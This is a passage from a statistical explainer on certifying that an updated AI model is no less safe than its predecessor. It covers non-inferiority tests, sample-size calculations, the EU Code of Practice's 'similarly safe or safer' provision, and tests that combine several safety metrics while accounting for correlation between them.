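| Privacy disclosure | +0.1 | −0.69 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| False statements | −0.8 | −1.57 | −0.03 | Below 0.001 |

Harmful compliance fails the non-inferiority test because a rise of up to about two points is compatible with the data. The largest p-value is 0.65, so the developer does not certify the new model, even though the other two metrics pass. Privacy disclosure passes only narrowly, with p = 0.04 on a score test, which is more reliable with so few discordant prompts.

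The developer would release the model under the no-detected-harm rule with the same tolerance. The lower limit for harmful compliance is above zero, so there is evidence of some rise, but that limit is well below one point. The data therefore don't show whether the rise is within the tolerance.

A failed certification is weak evidence against a model when the test is this small. If the two models were equally safe, disagreed as often as they do here, and had independent results across the three metrics, the developer would certify the new model only about 27% of the time.

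### How many prompts certification needs

For one pass-fail metric, the approximate number of prompts is

N = (1.645 + z)² q / (ε − d)²,

where q is the share of discordant prompts, d is the true change in the failure rate, and z is 0.842 for 80% power. With 3% discordant prompts, no true change and a tolerance of half a point,

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.03 / 0.005² ≈ 7,400.

With several metrics, the developer needs a higher chance of passing each one to keep an 80% chance of passing them all. For ten independent metrics, that chance is 0.8^(1/10), or about 97.8%, which raises z to 2.01.

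| Independent metrics | Power needed on each | Prompts per metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7,400 |
| 3 | 92.8% | 11,600 |
| 10 | 97.8% | 16,100 |
| 32 | 99.3% | 20,200 |

The number of prompts needed per metric grows slowly with the number of metrics, but a separate-benchmark design needs a new set of prompts for each metric. Ten benchmarks would need about 160,000 prompts and twice as many answers, because both models have to respond. In a shared-output design, about 16,000 prompts could serve all ten metrics.

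The distance between the true change and the tolerance has a larger effect on the number of prompts needed. Halving that distance quadruples the number. With a tolerance of half a point, one metric needs about 30,000 prompts if the new model is truly a quarter of a point worse, but fewer than 2,000 if the new model is half a point better.

The number of prompts needed also depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues also give a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores with known limits, however much they vary. With scores between 0 and 1, a half-point tolerance and one metric, the formula requires about 720,000 prompts. That is nearly a hundred times as many as the normal approximation requires, which makes use of the fact that two versions of a model usually agree.

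Their experiment with real data ran into this problem. They trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, trained them further, and proposed blends of the old and updated networks for release. Each of the ten digits was a slice with a tolerance of three points and only 35 to 37 test examples. In all five runs, the procedure returned the old network.

The further training in those runs used only the digits 0 to 4 and badly damaged the updated network. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with further training on all ten digits. Both kinds of blend now had higher average accuracy than the old network (95.7% and 95.4%, against 94.8%), but again no blend passed.

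With 36 examples, the Hoeffding bound allowed for an error of about 41 percentage points. A proposed network would have had to beat the old one by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the old one already gets more than 90% right. A better test would have helped, but not enough, because even if two networks agreed on all 36 examples, the data would be compatible with a rise in failures of up to 8 points. The experiment shows that the fallback to the old model works, but it includes no successful certification.

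### Setting the tolerance

A larger tolerance makes certification easier, so a developer has a reason to set it too high. Zhang and colleagues recommend basing the tolerance on what the score means in use, not on how uncertain the new model's results are. It also matters when the tolerance is set. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, fixed a tolerance of 0.02 for a loss in detection performance before using the true labels in their analysis, and required every comparison to pass.

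Drug trials offer a more developed method. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the established one. They first use earlier trials to estimate, cautiously, how much better the established drug is than a placebo. The tolerance has to be smaller than that benefit, or a drug no better than a placebo could pass. Researchers then judge how much of the benefit patients could reasonably give up for another advantage, such as fewer side effects. They often require the new drug to preserve at least half of the benefit.

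Suppose the established drug prevents at least four deaths per 100 patients compared with a placebo. Requiring a new drug to preserve half of that benefit gives a tolerance of two extra deaths per 100. Whether two is acceptable is still a medical judgement, and researchers may well choose a smaller number for a fatal disease.

The method is hard to apply to AI models. The nearest equivalent of a placebo would be a model without safety training. If that model fails on 40% of prompts and the predecessor on 5%, safety training prevents failures on 35% of prompts. Requiring the new model to preserve half of that benefit would set the tolerance at 17.5 points, so its failure rate could be as high as 22.5%. That would be far too high for most uses, so the comparison gives only an upper limit on the tolerance.

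A more useful starting point for setting the tolerance is the number of extra failures it allows. A one-point tolerance accepts up to 10,000 more failures per million outputs of the kind tested. That might be reasonable for small factual errors but not for instructions that help someone commit a serious crime. If the predecessor fails on only 0.2% of prompts, a one-point rise makes failures six times as common. Lowering the tolerance to 0.1 points would require about 18,500 prompts for that metric alone if exactly one of the two models fails on 0.3% of prompts.

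With enough data, a new model can be significantly worse than its predecessor and still pass a non-inferiority test. If the observed rise in the failure rate is 0.3 points, the standard error 0.1 and the tolerance 0.5, the confidence limits are about 0.14 and 0.46. The rate has almost certainly risen, but by less than the developer agreed to accept. A developer unwilling to release such a model has set its tolerance too high.

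### Who should have to prove what

The strongest reason to make the developer show non-inferiority is that the developer controls the evaluation. It chooses the number of prompts and pays for them. A small, noisy evaluation favours the developer if critics have to prove harm. Requiring the developer to prove non-inferiority gives it a reason to test more carefully. If the new model is not certified, users can still use its predecessor.

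Blocking a safe update can also cause harm. If a new model would reduce the failure rate by half a percentage point across a million requests a day, each day of delay means 5,000 failures that the update would have prevented. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 32 slices and 512 observations per slice, the developer kept the old model 76% of the time, although the new one was better on every slice. A non-inferiority requirement also gives developers a reason to test fewer metrics, because each added metric can only lower the chance of certification. Fixing the list of metrics in advance, preferably with someone outside the company, would remove much of that incentive.

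The harm from delaying a release depends on the predecessor. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in it, keeping it in service may be more dangerous than releasing a repaired model after limited testing, so a developer might reasonably accept a higher risk of false certification. Raising the significance level from 5% to 20% would reduce the number of prompts needed in the one-metric example from 7,400 to about 3,400. The case for requiring non-inferiority is much stronger for an ordinary upgrade, where the old model can stay in service for a few more weeks.

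The no-detected-harm rule is still useful as an alarm. A developer that runs many small checks during training may want to know when something has clearly gone wrong, without stopping work every time the evidence is inconclusive. A decision to release the model requires the stronger result, evidence that safety has not fallen.

### The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI includes a comparison of this kind but does not say whether a developer must show statistically that safety has not fallen or need only fail to find a statistically significant fall. Appendix 2.2 of the Code's chapter on the most advanced models explains when a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model for one systemic risk, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A predecessor can be the reference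 model if, among other conditions, it was on the market before the Code appeared or has completed the full risk assessment.

The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise, or know of any difference between the models that could materially increase it. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must also be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's scores. These benchmarks measure capabilities, so a lower score means the model is less able to do something dangerous. The Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

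The word "all" gives this condition the same structure as an intersection-union test, since one benchmark above the limit is enough to fail. But "margin of error" could mean either a small tolerance, chosen because a difference of that size does not matter, or the statistical uncertainty of the scores. Under the second reading, a developer might argue that any difference within the noise is acceptable, which would be the no-detected-harm rule.

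Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, the reference model answers 20% correctly, and the new model's results differ on 10% of the questions. The one-sided 95% margin of error for the difference in scores is about 3.7 points. With a tolerance of one point, the new model could score up to 24.7% under the no-detected-harm rule, but only up to 17.3% under the non-inferiority rule.

The rest of Appendix 2.2 supports the stricter reading. The word "negligible" makes it hard to justify a margin of several points. The Code also tells developers to account for measurement errors and missing information "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". Greater uncertainty makes the condition harder to meet under a non-inferiority test, as a safety margin should, but easier to meet under the no-detected-harm rule. However, the appendix doesn't specify a test, significance level, power or numerical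 tolerance. The Code's glossary mentions sample size, statistical significance and power only as examples of ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

A developer does not need independent external evaluators for a model classified as similarly safe, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists an exemption from publishing summaries of safety reports. A false finding of similar safety could therefore remove some of the checks that might have revealed the mistake.

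The Code is still voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the official text and states that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. The page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

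The obligations behind the Code are binding. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, these requests show that the office expects developers either to sign the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way.

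Developers still have considerable freedom in how they test. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make biological risk evaluations hard to compare across companies. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation, without having to disclose that this is a decision, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For a claim under Appendix 2.2, a useful disclosure would include the tolerance for each benchmark, the release rule, the number of questions and the share of questions on which the two models' results differed.

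## Combining per-metric results into one test

An intersection-union test certifies a new model only if every metric passes. For an alarm, a rise on any one metric should be enough to trigger it. The usual null hypothesis is that no expected failure rate has changed (d_j = 0 for every metric j), and the alternative is that at least one rate has risen.

Testing each metric at the 5% level and raising the alarm if any result is significant produces too many false alarms. With m independent metrics and no true change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 14% for three metrics and 40% for ten. Penn State's statistics course page *Inferences Regarding Multivariate Population Mean* gives the general formula and calls the uncorrected approach liberal.

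### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of metrics. With three metrics, the developer rejects the null hypothesis if any p-value is at or below 0.05/3, or 0.0167. Multiplying the smallest p-value by three and comparing it with 0.05 gives the same result. The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

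P(some p_j ≤ 0.05/m) ≤ m × 0.05/m = 0.05.

This holds regardless of how the metrics are related. In the running example, the smallest p-value is 0.0178, for harmful compliance, so the corrected value is 0.054, just too high to raise the alarm. If one more of the 28 disagreements had counted against the new model (21 to 7), the corrected value would have been 0.019.

Bonferroni uses only the smallest p-value, so it is best at detecting a large rise on one metric. Tamhane and Dmitrienko (2010), in *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, note that it is insensitive when every endpoint (measured outcome) shows a small or modest effect. If ten metrics each had a p-value of 0.04, all pointing to harm, the corrected p-value would be 0.40.

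Holm's method shows which metrics have worsened. The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.30, Bonferroni identifies only the first metric. Holm also identifies the second, because 0.020 is below 0.05/2. The chance of wrongly identifying any metric is still at most 5%. But Holm's first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so it raises an alarm only when Bonferroni would, and in the running example it stops at that step.

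The developer can also divide the 5% unequally. If it had given 4% to harmful compliance and 0.5% to each of the other metrics, the p-value of 0.018 would have triggered the alarm. The fixed-sequence procedure, which Tamhane and Dmitrienko also describe, tests metrics in a set order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first non-significant result. Here it would trigger the alarm if harmful compliance came first, but not if privacy did. Both methods are valid only if the developer sets the shares or the order before seeing any results.

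### Pooled counts, the largest drop and Fisher's method

Kübler and colleagues propose three other ways to combine exact McNemar tests from several independent benchmarks.

The pooled test adds up the discordant prompts from all metrics and runs one McNemar test on the totals. It is most powerful when every metric gets slightly worse, because the small increases in failures add up. It can miss a large increase in failures on one metric, because the other metrics dilute it and any improvements on them offset it.

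A calculation for ten independent metrics with equal numbers of discordant prompts shows how much the pattern matters. The figures are the true rises, in standard errors of one metric's change, that give 80% power:

| Pattern of harm | Bonferroni | Pooled test |
|---|---|---|
| One metric rises | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| All ten rise equally | 1.5 each | 0.8 each |

The largest-drop test standardises the change on each metric,

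z_j = (b_j − c_j) / √(b_j + c_j),

and takes the highest value. To find out how often chance alone would produce a value that high, the developer simulates fair coin tosses for the discordant prompts on every metric, thousands of times. Like Bonferroni, this test is best for harm concentrated in one place.

Fisher's method combines the p-values themselves:

F = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_m).

If nothing has changed and the p-values are independent, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, so each metric contributes 2 on average. A p-value of 0.01 contributes 9.2, while a p-value of 0.97 contributes almost nothing. Several moderately low p-values can therefore be significant together even if none is significant alone.

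The pooled test's result doesn't depend on how the developer groups the prompts. If the developer splits one privacy benchmark into five topics, the pooled count stays the same, but the other methods' results change.

### Four p-values for the running example

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Largest drop | 0.043 |
| Bonferroni | 0.054 |
| Fisher | 0.15 |
| Pooled count (39 against 34) | 0.32 |

The pooled p-value is high because the eight-failure improvement on false statements offsets most of the twelve-failure rise in harmful compliance. The net change is five failures across 73 disagreements. In the Bonferroni test, the improvement does not offset the rise, and the false-statement metric affects the result only by increasing the number of metrics from two to three.

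Fisher's method falls in between. Harmful compliance contributes 8.05 to the statistic, privacy 1.39 and false statements 0.05. The total is 9.49, below the 12.59 needed for significance at the 5% level. With only the first two metrics, the p-value would have been 0.051. Including false statements, on which the new model did better, nearly triples it.

The largest-drop test and Bonferroni give different results because failure counts are whole numbers, which makes the probability of a given standardized rise differ between metrics. Harmful compliance rose by 2.27 standard errors. If the two models were equally safe, a rise at least that large would occur with probability 1.8% on harmful compliance, 1.7% on privacy and 0.8% on false statements. Bonferroni in effect counts the 1.8% three times, which gives a total above 5%. The largest-drop test uses the three actual probabilities, which brings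 the result below 5%.

The developer scored the same outputs on all three metrics, so the results may be related. A single answer that newly fails on two metrics adds two disagreements to the pooled count. The pooled and Fisher p-values of 0.32 and 0.15 are therefore valid only if results on the three metrics are independent. Fisher's method rejects too often when they are positively correlated. The largest-drop figure also assumes independence, but this matters little here because adding the three probabilities gives an upper limit of 4.4% for two interchangeable models, however the metrics are related.

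### Tests on compressed language models

Kübler and colleagues tried the three tests on models that developers had modified to run faster or use less memory. Their six benchmarks contain 25,282 questions in total on subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The benchmarks measure accuracy rather than safety, so a failure here means a wrong answer.

The first simulations used 1 to 20 benchmarks, each with 500 to 10,000 questions, and the two models disagreed on 10% of the questions. When there was no true change, all three tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time or less. When the error rate rose by 0.4 percentage points on every benchmark, the pooled test detected the rise most often. When it rose by 1.6 points on only one benchmark, the largest-drop test detected the rise most often. Fisher's method ranked between the other two in both cases.

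For the real comparisons, the baseline was Llama 3.1 8B at its normal precision. Some of the results were:

| Version | Rise in error rate (points) | Pooled p | Largest-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command run again | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Different hardware | −0.14 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
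| 4-bit weights | 1.73 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

Four runs changed only the hardware, the serving software or nothing at all. None of them triggered an alarm, and the lowest of their twelve p-values was 0.56. Four runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, so the simulations are better evidence of that rate.

All three tests flagged the version with the 8-bit cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier text at lower precision. Its overall accuracy fell by 0.79 points. The decline would have been easy to miss from the six scores alone, because accuracy was unchanged on two benchmarks and slightly higher on a third. Most of the excess errors came from the two benchmarks in mathematics and general knowledge, which had 927 new failures and 740 new successes.

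For the version with 8-bit weights, the result depended on the choice of test. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it had 17 new failures and 4 new successes. The largest-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013. In the pooled test, small improvements on two much larger benchmarks offset part of the loss, and the p-value was 0.21. The drop on GPQA could be a real loss on one kind of question or a false alarm. A new run with more science questions would be the obvious way to find out.

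Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a model if any of the three tests rejects at the chosen level. By the same argument as for Bonferroni, the false-alarm rate of this rule is at most three times the level, or 15% when each test uses 5%. The rate was usually lower in the simulations, because the three tests use the same data and tend to give false alarms together.

At 5% per test, this rule flags 8 of the 13 altered versions of Llama and Mistral models. A rule that flags accuracy drops of more than two points would have caught only two of those eight. One of the other six was Llama 3.3 70B with an 8-bit cache, whose accuracy fell by 0.29 points and whose lowest p-value was 2.5%, in the pooled test. To guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate for the whole rule, each test would need a level of 1.67%, and this version would no longer be flagged. Neither would the running example, because only its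 largest-drop result is below 5% and none is below 1.67%.

Tamhane and Dmitrienko describe a less wasteful hybrid method from clinical statistics. It takes the lower of two p-values, one from Bonferroni and one from a test that adds up the effects, then uses resampling to estimate how often chance would produce a value that low. The method has good power whether the effects are concentrated in a few metrics or spread across many, but it requires more computation.

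These tests may work less well on safety evaluations than on the accuracy benchmarks. The 8-bit cache changed the score on 2,283 questions, but a safety metric with rare failures may have only a few prompts on which the two models' scores differ. Some safety metrics also use grades instead of passes and failures. For graded metrics, Kübler and colleagues randomly swap the two models' scores on each prompt and count how often this produces a decline at least as large as the observed one. On one graded benchmark, the p-value for the version with 4-bit weights was 0.00001 with this method and 0.042 when the grades were first converted to passes and failures.

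### Classical tests for several outcomes

Medical researchers faced the same problem decades earlier, with treatments that affect several outcomes at once. Their tests work with the whole list of observed changes and use the correlations between them, so they suit a shared-output design. Restated for failure rates, all of the following tests have the null hypothesis that no metric has changed, but they differ in the alternative:

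| Test | Alternative | If some metrics improve and others worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Hotelling's T² | Some rate has changed, in either direction | Both kinds of change count towards rejection |
| O'Brien's sum tests | All rates have risen by the same standardised amount | Changes usually cancel |
| Wei-Lachin | No rate has fallen and at least one has risen | Changes cancel |
| Follmann | No rate has fallen and at least one has risen | Improvements can help to trigger the alarm |
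| Perlman | No rate has fallen and at least one has risen | Depends on the correlations |

Except in Hotelling's test, a mixed result such as the running example fits neither the null hypothesis of "no change" nor the alternative. Rejecting the null therefore does not prove the alternative, and what a rejection means depends on how the statistic handles improvements.

Hotelling's T² extends the t-test to several outcomes. Let d̂ be the list of observed changes over N prompts and S the covariance matrix of the differences on single prompts. Then

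T² = N d̂′ S⁻¹ d̂.

Reversing the sign of every change leaves T² the same, so a model that is safer on every metric gets the same T² as one that is less safe by the same amounts. When the metrics are unrelated and there are many prompts, T² is approximately the sum of the squared z_j. In the running example, that sum is 5.14 + 0.04 + 2.91, or about 8.1, which gives p = 0.044. More than a third of the total comes from the improvement on false statements. Without that improvement, T² would be about 5.2 and p about 0.16.

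Lachin (2014), in *Applications of the Wei-Lachin Multivariate One-Sided Test for Multiple Outcomes*, considers this kind of test inappropriate for showing a benefit, because its alternative hypothesis includes treatments that are worse on one or both outcomes. The same objection applies to using it to show harm.

### Adding up the changes

O'Brien proposed one-sided alternatives in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984). The simplest, the ordinary least squares test, adds the t-statistics of the separate metrics and divides by the square root of the sum of all entries in their correlation matrix:

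t_OLS = (t₁ + … + t_m) / √(sum of all r_jk).

Tamhane and Dmitrienko illustrate the combined test with an arthritis trial that measured pain and physical function. The t-statistics were 1.67 and 2.18 and the correlation was 0.36, so the combined statistic was 3.85/√2.72, or 2.33. Its one-sided p-value was 0.011, which was significant at the trial's 2.5% level. With a Bonferroni correction, neither result would have been significant, because the lower p-value was 0.015 and had to be at most 0.0125.

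Another of O'Brien's tests, generalised least squares, gives less weight to metrics that are highly correlated with the rest, because they add little new information. However, the weights can become negative. Suppose one metric has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two others, which have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. If the standardised changes are −4, −0.5 and −0.5, every failure rate has fallen, yet the combined statistic is +1.69 and the new model is judged worse at the 5% level. Tamhane and Dmitrienko warn of this problem and recommend the ordinary least squares version.

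O'Brien also proposed a test that ranks all the observations on each outcome and compares the sums of the ranks. It had relatively good power in all his simulations, but pass-fail scores may cause too many false rejections. *Multivariate Rank-Based Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2023) reports this problem in simulations with three continuous outcomes and one discrete outcome.

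The Wei-Lachin test can be simpler still. In its basic form, it divides the sum of the observed changes by the standard error of that sum, including the covariances:

Z = (d̂₁ + … + d̂_m) / SE(d̂₁ + … + d̂_m).

In a shared-output design, the developer can count how many more metrics the new model fails than its predecessor for each prompt, then apply an ordinary paired test to those counts. This automatically accounts for the correlations. If the metrics in the running example were unrelated, the sum would be 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.85 and a p-value of 0.28. O'Brien's ordinary test would give a p-value of 0.33. Neither result indicates harm, for the same reason that the pooled count doesn't.

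The basic Wei-Lachin test gives a difference of one percentage point the same weight on every metric, while O'Brien's test gives a difference of one standard error the same weight. If the models disagree a tenth as often on one metric as on another, O'Brien's test gives a percentage point on that metric about 3.2 times as much weight. This may suit a metric that tracks rare, serious failures, but the extra weight comes only from the rarity of disagreements and would be the same if the failures were minor.

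When the changes are in the same direction, adding them reduces the amount of data needed. In Lachin's example of two outcomes with equal effects and a correlation of 0.5, the Wei-Lachin test needs 39% fewer participants than separate tests with a Bonferroni correction and 32% fewer than a test like T². The 39% figure somewhat overstates the saving, because it assumes that each separate test must have 90% power, when a significant result from any one of them is enough to raise an alarm.

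Lachin's example from a diabetes trial shows both the benefit and the limits of combining results into one test. Researchers compared a lifestyle programme with the drug metformin on five pass-fail risk factors. A combined diagnosis, which required at least three of the five, showed no significant difference (18.2% against 20.1%, p = 0.22), while the basic Wei-Lachin test on the five factors gave p = 0.009. But the difference came almost entirely from waist size and blood fats. The smallest single p-value was 0.0015, so a Bonferroni correction would have given 0.0075, slightly lower than the Wei-Lachin result.

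*A CV-TMLE global test approach to improve power* (2026) criticises O'Brien's tests because no fixed set of weights is best for every pattern of harm. Lachin defends equal weights by arguing that they minimise the worst possible loss of power compared with the ideal weights, which nobody knows in advance. His argument requires a condition that positively correlated metrics usually meet, and it covers only cases in which no metric improves.

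### Follmann's and Perlman's tests

Follmann's test (1996) is a one-sided version of Hotelling's T² test. The developer rejects the null hypothesis if T² is significant at the 10% level and the sum of the changes is positive. Reversing the signs of all the changes does not affect T², so if nothing has changed, the sum is as likely to be positive as negative even when T² is significant. The developer therefore rejects a true null hypothesis half as often as with T² alone, which makes the level of the test 5%.

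The running example meets both conditions of Follmann's test, since T² is about 8.1, above the required 6.25, and the sum is +0.5 points. The new model is therefore judged worse, with p = 0.022 if the metrics are unrelated. But this result depends on the new model's improvement in the rate of false statements. Without that improvement, T² would have been only 5.2 and the test would not have rejected.

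A larger conflict between metrics makes this worse. Suppose one failure rate truly rises by five points and another falls by five, with small and equal standard errors. T² will almost always be significant, and the sum will be positive about half the time by chance, so the test will classify the new model as worse in about half of all evaluations.

The sum also depends on the scale of the scores. Chongcharoen (2009), in *Powers of some one-sided multivariate tests with unknown population covariance matrix*, divides each change by its standard deviation before adding, and recommends this version when the variances may differ. In his simulations, the power of Follmann's original test ranged from 31 percentage points below that of this version to 12 points above it.

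Perlman's likelihood-ratio test compares how well the data fit no change in any rate with how well they fit the best-fitting set of changes in which no rate falls. When the metrics are uncorrelated, that set replaces any observed improvement with zero. With many prompts, the statistic is then approximately the sum of the squares of the positive z_j. The improvement on false statements in the running example therefore has almost no effect, and the statistic is about 5.2, with a p-value of 0.056.

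Correlation can change this. Suppose two metrics have a known correlation of 0.9 and standardised changes of −0.5 and −2.0. Both observed failure rates have fallen, but such different results are unlikely for highly correlated metrics if the true rates have not changed. A true rise of 1.3 on the first metric and no change on the second fits the data better than no change on either. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 8.9, above the 5% cut-off of about 4.9, so the test rejects the hypothesis of no change in favour of harm.

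Perlman and Wu (2002), in *A defense of the likelihood ratio test for one-sided and order-restricted alternatives*, respond to criticism of this kind of behaviour. In Tamhane and Dmitrienko's summary, Perlman and Wu attribute the problem to a null hypothesis that contains only "no change". Expanding the null hypothesis to include every case outside the alternative would remove the problem but make the calculations difficult. Either way, a developer cannot conclude that safety has fallen just because the test rejects "no change".

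Choosing a more powerful test doesn't solve the problem either. *The Emperor's New Tests* (Perlman and Wu, 1999) examines several tests that are more powerful than likelihood-ratio tests at the same significance level. One of them can lead to the conclusion that every true average is positive when every observed average is negative.

Simplified versions of Perlman's test can produce too many false rejections when samples are small. Chongcharoen tested one by Tang, Gnecco and Geller that treats the estimated covariances as exact. With three outcomes and a 5% target, the false rejection rate was about 25% with 6 observations and 8.5% with 20. An adjusted cut-off brought it close to 5%.

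### Requiring non-inferiority and one improvement

A developer who wants a reason to replace the old model can combine non-inferiority tests with a search for improvement. Tamhane and Dmitrienko describe a rule of this kind for drug trials, where a treatment must be no worse than the control on any endpoint, within a tolerance, and better on at least one. For a new AI model, the rule has two conditions:

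- Every metric passes its non-inferiority test at the 5% level.
- At least one metric shows a fall in the failure rate at the 5%/m level.

As with the intersection-union test, the whole rule approves an unqualified model at most 5% of the time, and the developer doesn't need to divide the 5% between the two conditions.

In Tamhane and Dmitrienko's example, an Alzheimer's trial compared a drug with a placebo on a memory test and a doctor's overall rating. The non-inferiority statistics were 3.43 and 2.47, both above the required 1.97. The statistics for improvement were 2.45 and 1.65, and the larger exceeded the required 2.25. The drug passed, although it would have failed a rule requiring a significant improvement on both outcomes.

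The new model in the running example fails both conditions. With a one-point tolerance, it does not pass the non-inferiority test on harmful compliance. Its improvement on false statements has a p-value of 0.067, or 0.20 after correction for three metrics. Only 15 of the 22 disagreements on false statements favoured the new model, and it needed at least 17 to count as an improvement after the correction.

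The test for improvement must be one-sided, because a two-sided test can also be significant when the new model is worse. Lachin describes an earlier rule by Bloch, Lai and Tubert-Bitter that combined non-inferiority with a significant T². Suppose two unrelated failure rates each rise by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.5. Both metrics pass their non-inferiority tests, and T² is about 18, above the cut-off of 6. The rule would therefore count the new model as an improvement even though it is worse on both metrics. Perlman and Wu (2004), in *A Note on One-Sided Tests with Multiple Endpoints*, proposed replacing T² with Perlman's one-sided test.

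Even with a one-sided test, a new model can pass by improving on one metric while getting slightly worse on all the others, as long as each decline stays within its tolerance. The developer can reduce this risk by naming in advance the metric that the new model must improve, preferably the one that prompted the update. The test for improvement then needs no correction for multiple metrics, and a chance improvement on another metric cannot justify the release.

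## How correlation between metrics changes the error rates

The pooled count and Fisher's method assume that chance affects each metric separately. When chance pushes several failure rates up or down together, both tests produce more false alarms than intended, while a Bonferroni correction produces fewer. A developer can fix most of this, but the right fix depends on the source of the correlation.

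### Sources of dependence

In a shared-output design, one answer can change several scores at once. If the new model happens to comply with a request that its predecessor refused, the answer may fail on harmful compliance, privacy disclosure and false statements together. A refusal usually passes on all three.

Prompts built from the same seed request also give related results. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expands 200 harmful requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, with up to 15 harmful variants of each request per language. A model that mishandles one request will probably mishandle many of its variants, so these prompts provide far less information than 216,486 unrelated ones would.

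Related prompts can make a test on even a single metric give too many false alarms. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated questions in clusters of 8 to 24. The true standard error of a model's average score was about 1.4 to 2.1 times the estimate that ignored the clusters. If the same factors applied to the change between two models, a 5% test would give false alarms 12% to 22% of the time. The factor may be smaller in a paired comparison, because a cluster's difficulty cancels out when it is the same for both models.

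A judge that scores several metrics can make related errors on all of them. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) applied the scoring methods of five safety benchmarks to the same responses from 13 open models. Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9). On one set of prompts, the average unsafe rate ranged from about 12% to 97% depending on the scoring method.

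Some judge errors are random misreadings of single answers, which add noise to several metrics at once, while others depend on the answer's style. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a finding that an apologetic opening alone can shift judges' preferences by up to 98%, so a new model that apologises more might look safer on every metric. Correcting for correlation would not reveal this mistake. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends having people label a sample of the answers, then using those labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct the test.

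A model's general tendency to refuse also moves many metrics together. If a developer trains a model to refuse more readily, harmful compliance may fall for fraud, weapons and drugs at once. These are real changes in the model rather than sampling noise, so they affect a test's power but not its rate of false alarms. Two benchmarks with unrelated prompts can have independent sampling errors even if their failure rates have always moved together from one model to the next.

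### Ten identical metrics

Suppose a developer has ten metrics whose results are perfectly correlated, and nothing has truly changed. All ten p-values are then the same number p, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

With Bonferroni, the developer raises an alarm only if p is at or below 0.05/10, which happens 0.5% of the time. Fisher's statistic becomes −20 ln p, and the cut-off for ten metrics is 31.41. The test therefore rejects when

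p ≤ e^(−31.41/20) ≈ 0.208,

so its real rate of false alarms is about 21%. The pooled count does even worse, because it treats ten copies of each disagreement as ten separate pieces of evidence.

The table gives approximate false-alarm rates for large samples, including a case in which every pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.5:

| Test at a nominal 5% | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Identical |
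|---|---|---|---|
| Any metric significant, no correction | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Fisher | 5% | 18% | 21% |
| Pooled count | 5% | 24% | 30% |
| O'Brien's ordinary sum test | 5% | 5% | 5% |

O'Brien's test keeps its false positive rate at the chosen level because its formula includes the correlations. The largest-drop test is almost identical to Bonferroni if the developer simulates the metrics as independent.

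When a test adds up results across metrics, even a weak positive correlation raises the false alarm rate. With ten metrics and a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, the pooled count gives false alarms about 12% of the time. Negative correlation lowers the rate, to about 1% with two metrics and a correlation of −0.5.

Bonferroni's errors do less harm to an alarm's credibility, but they reduce power. With ten identical metrics, the developer needs about 89% more prompts to reach 80% power than with a single test at the 5% level. The loss is much smaller at moderate correlations. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared every pair. Without correction, the six correlated comparisons had a 19.2% chance of producing at least one false alarm, compared with 26.5% for independent tests. Bonferroni lowered that chance to 4.2%, close to the intended 5%.

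### Why the intersection-union test keeps its level

Correlation between metrics can change the intersection-union test's power, but it cannot raise the test's rate of false certification above 5%, because that limit comes from a single metric's test.

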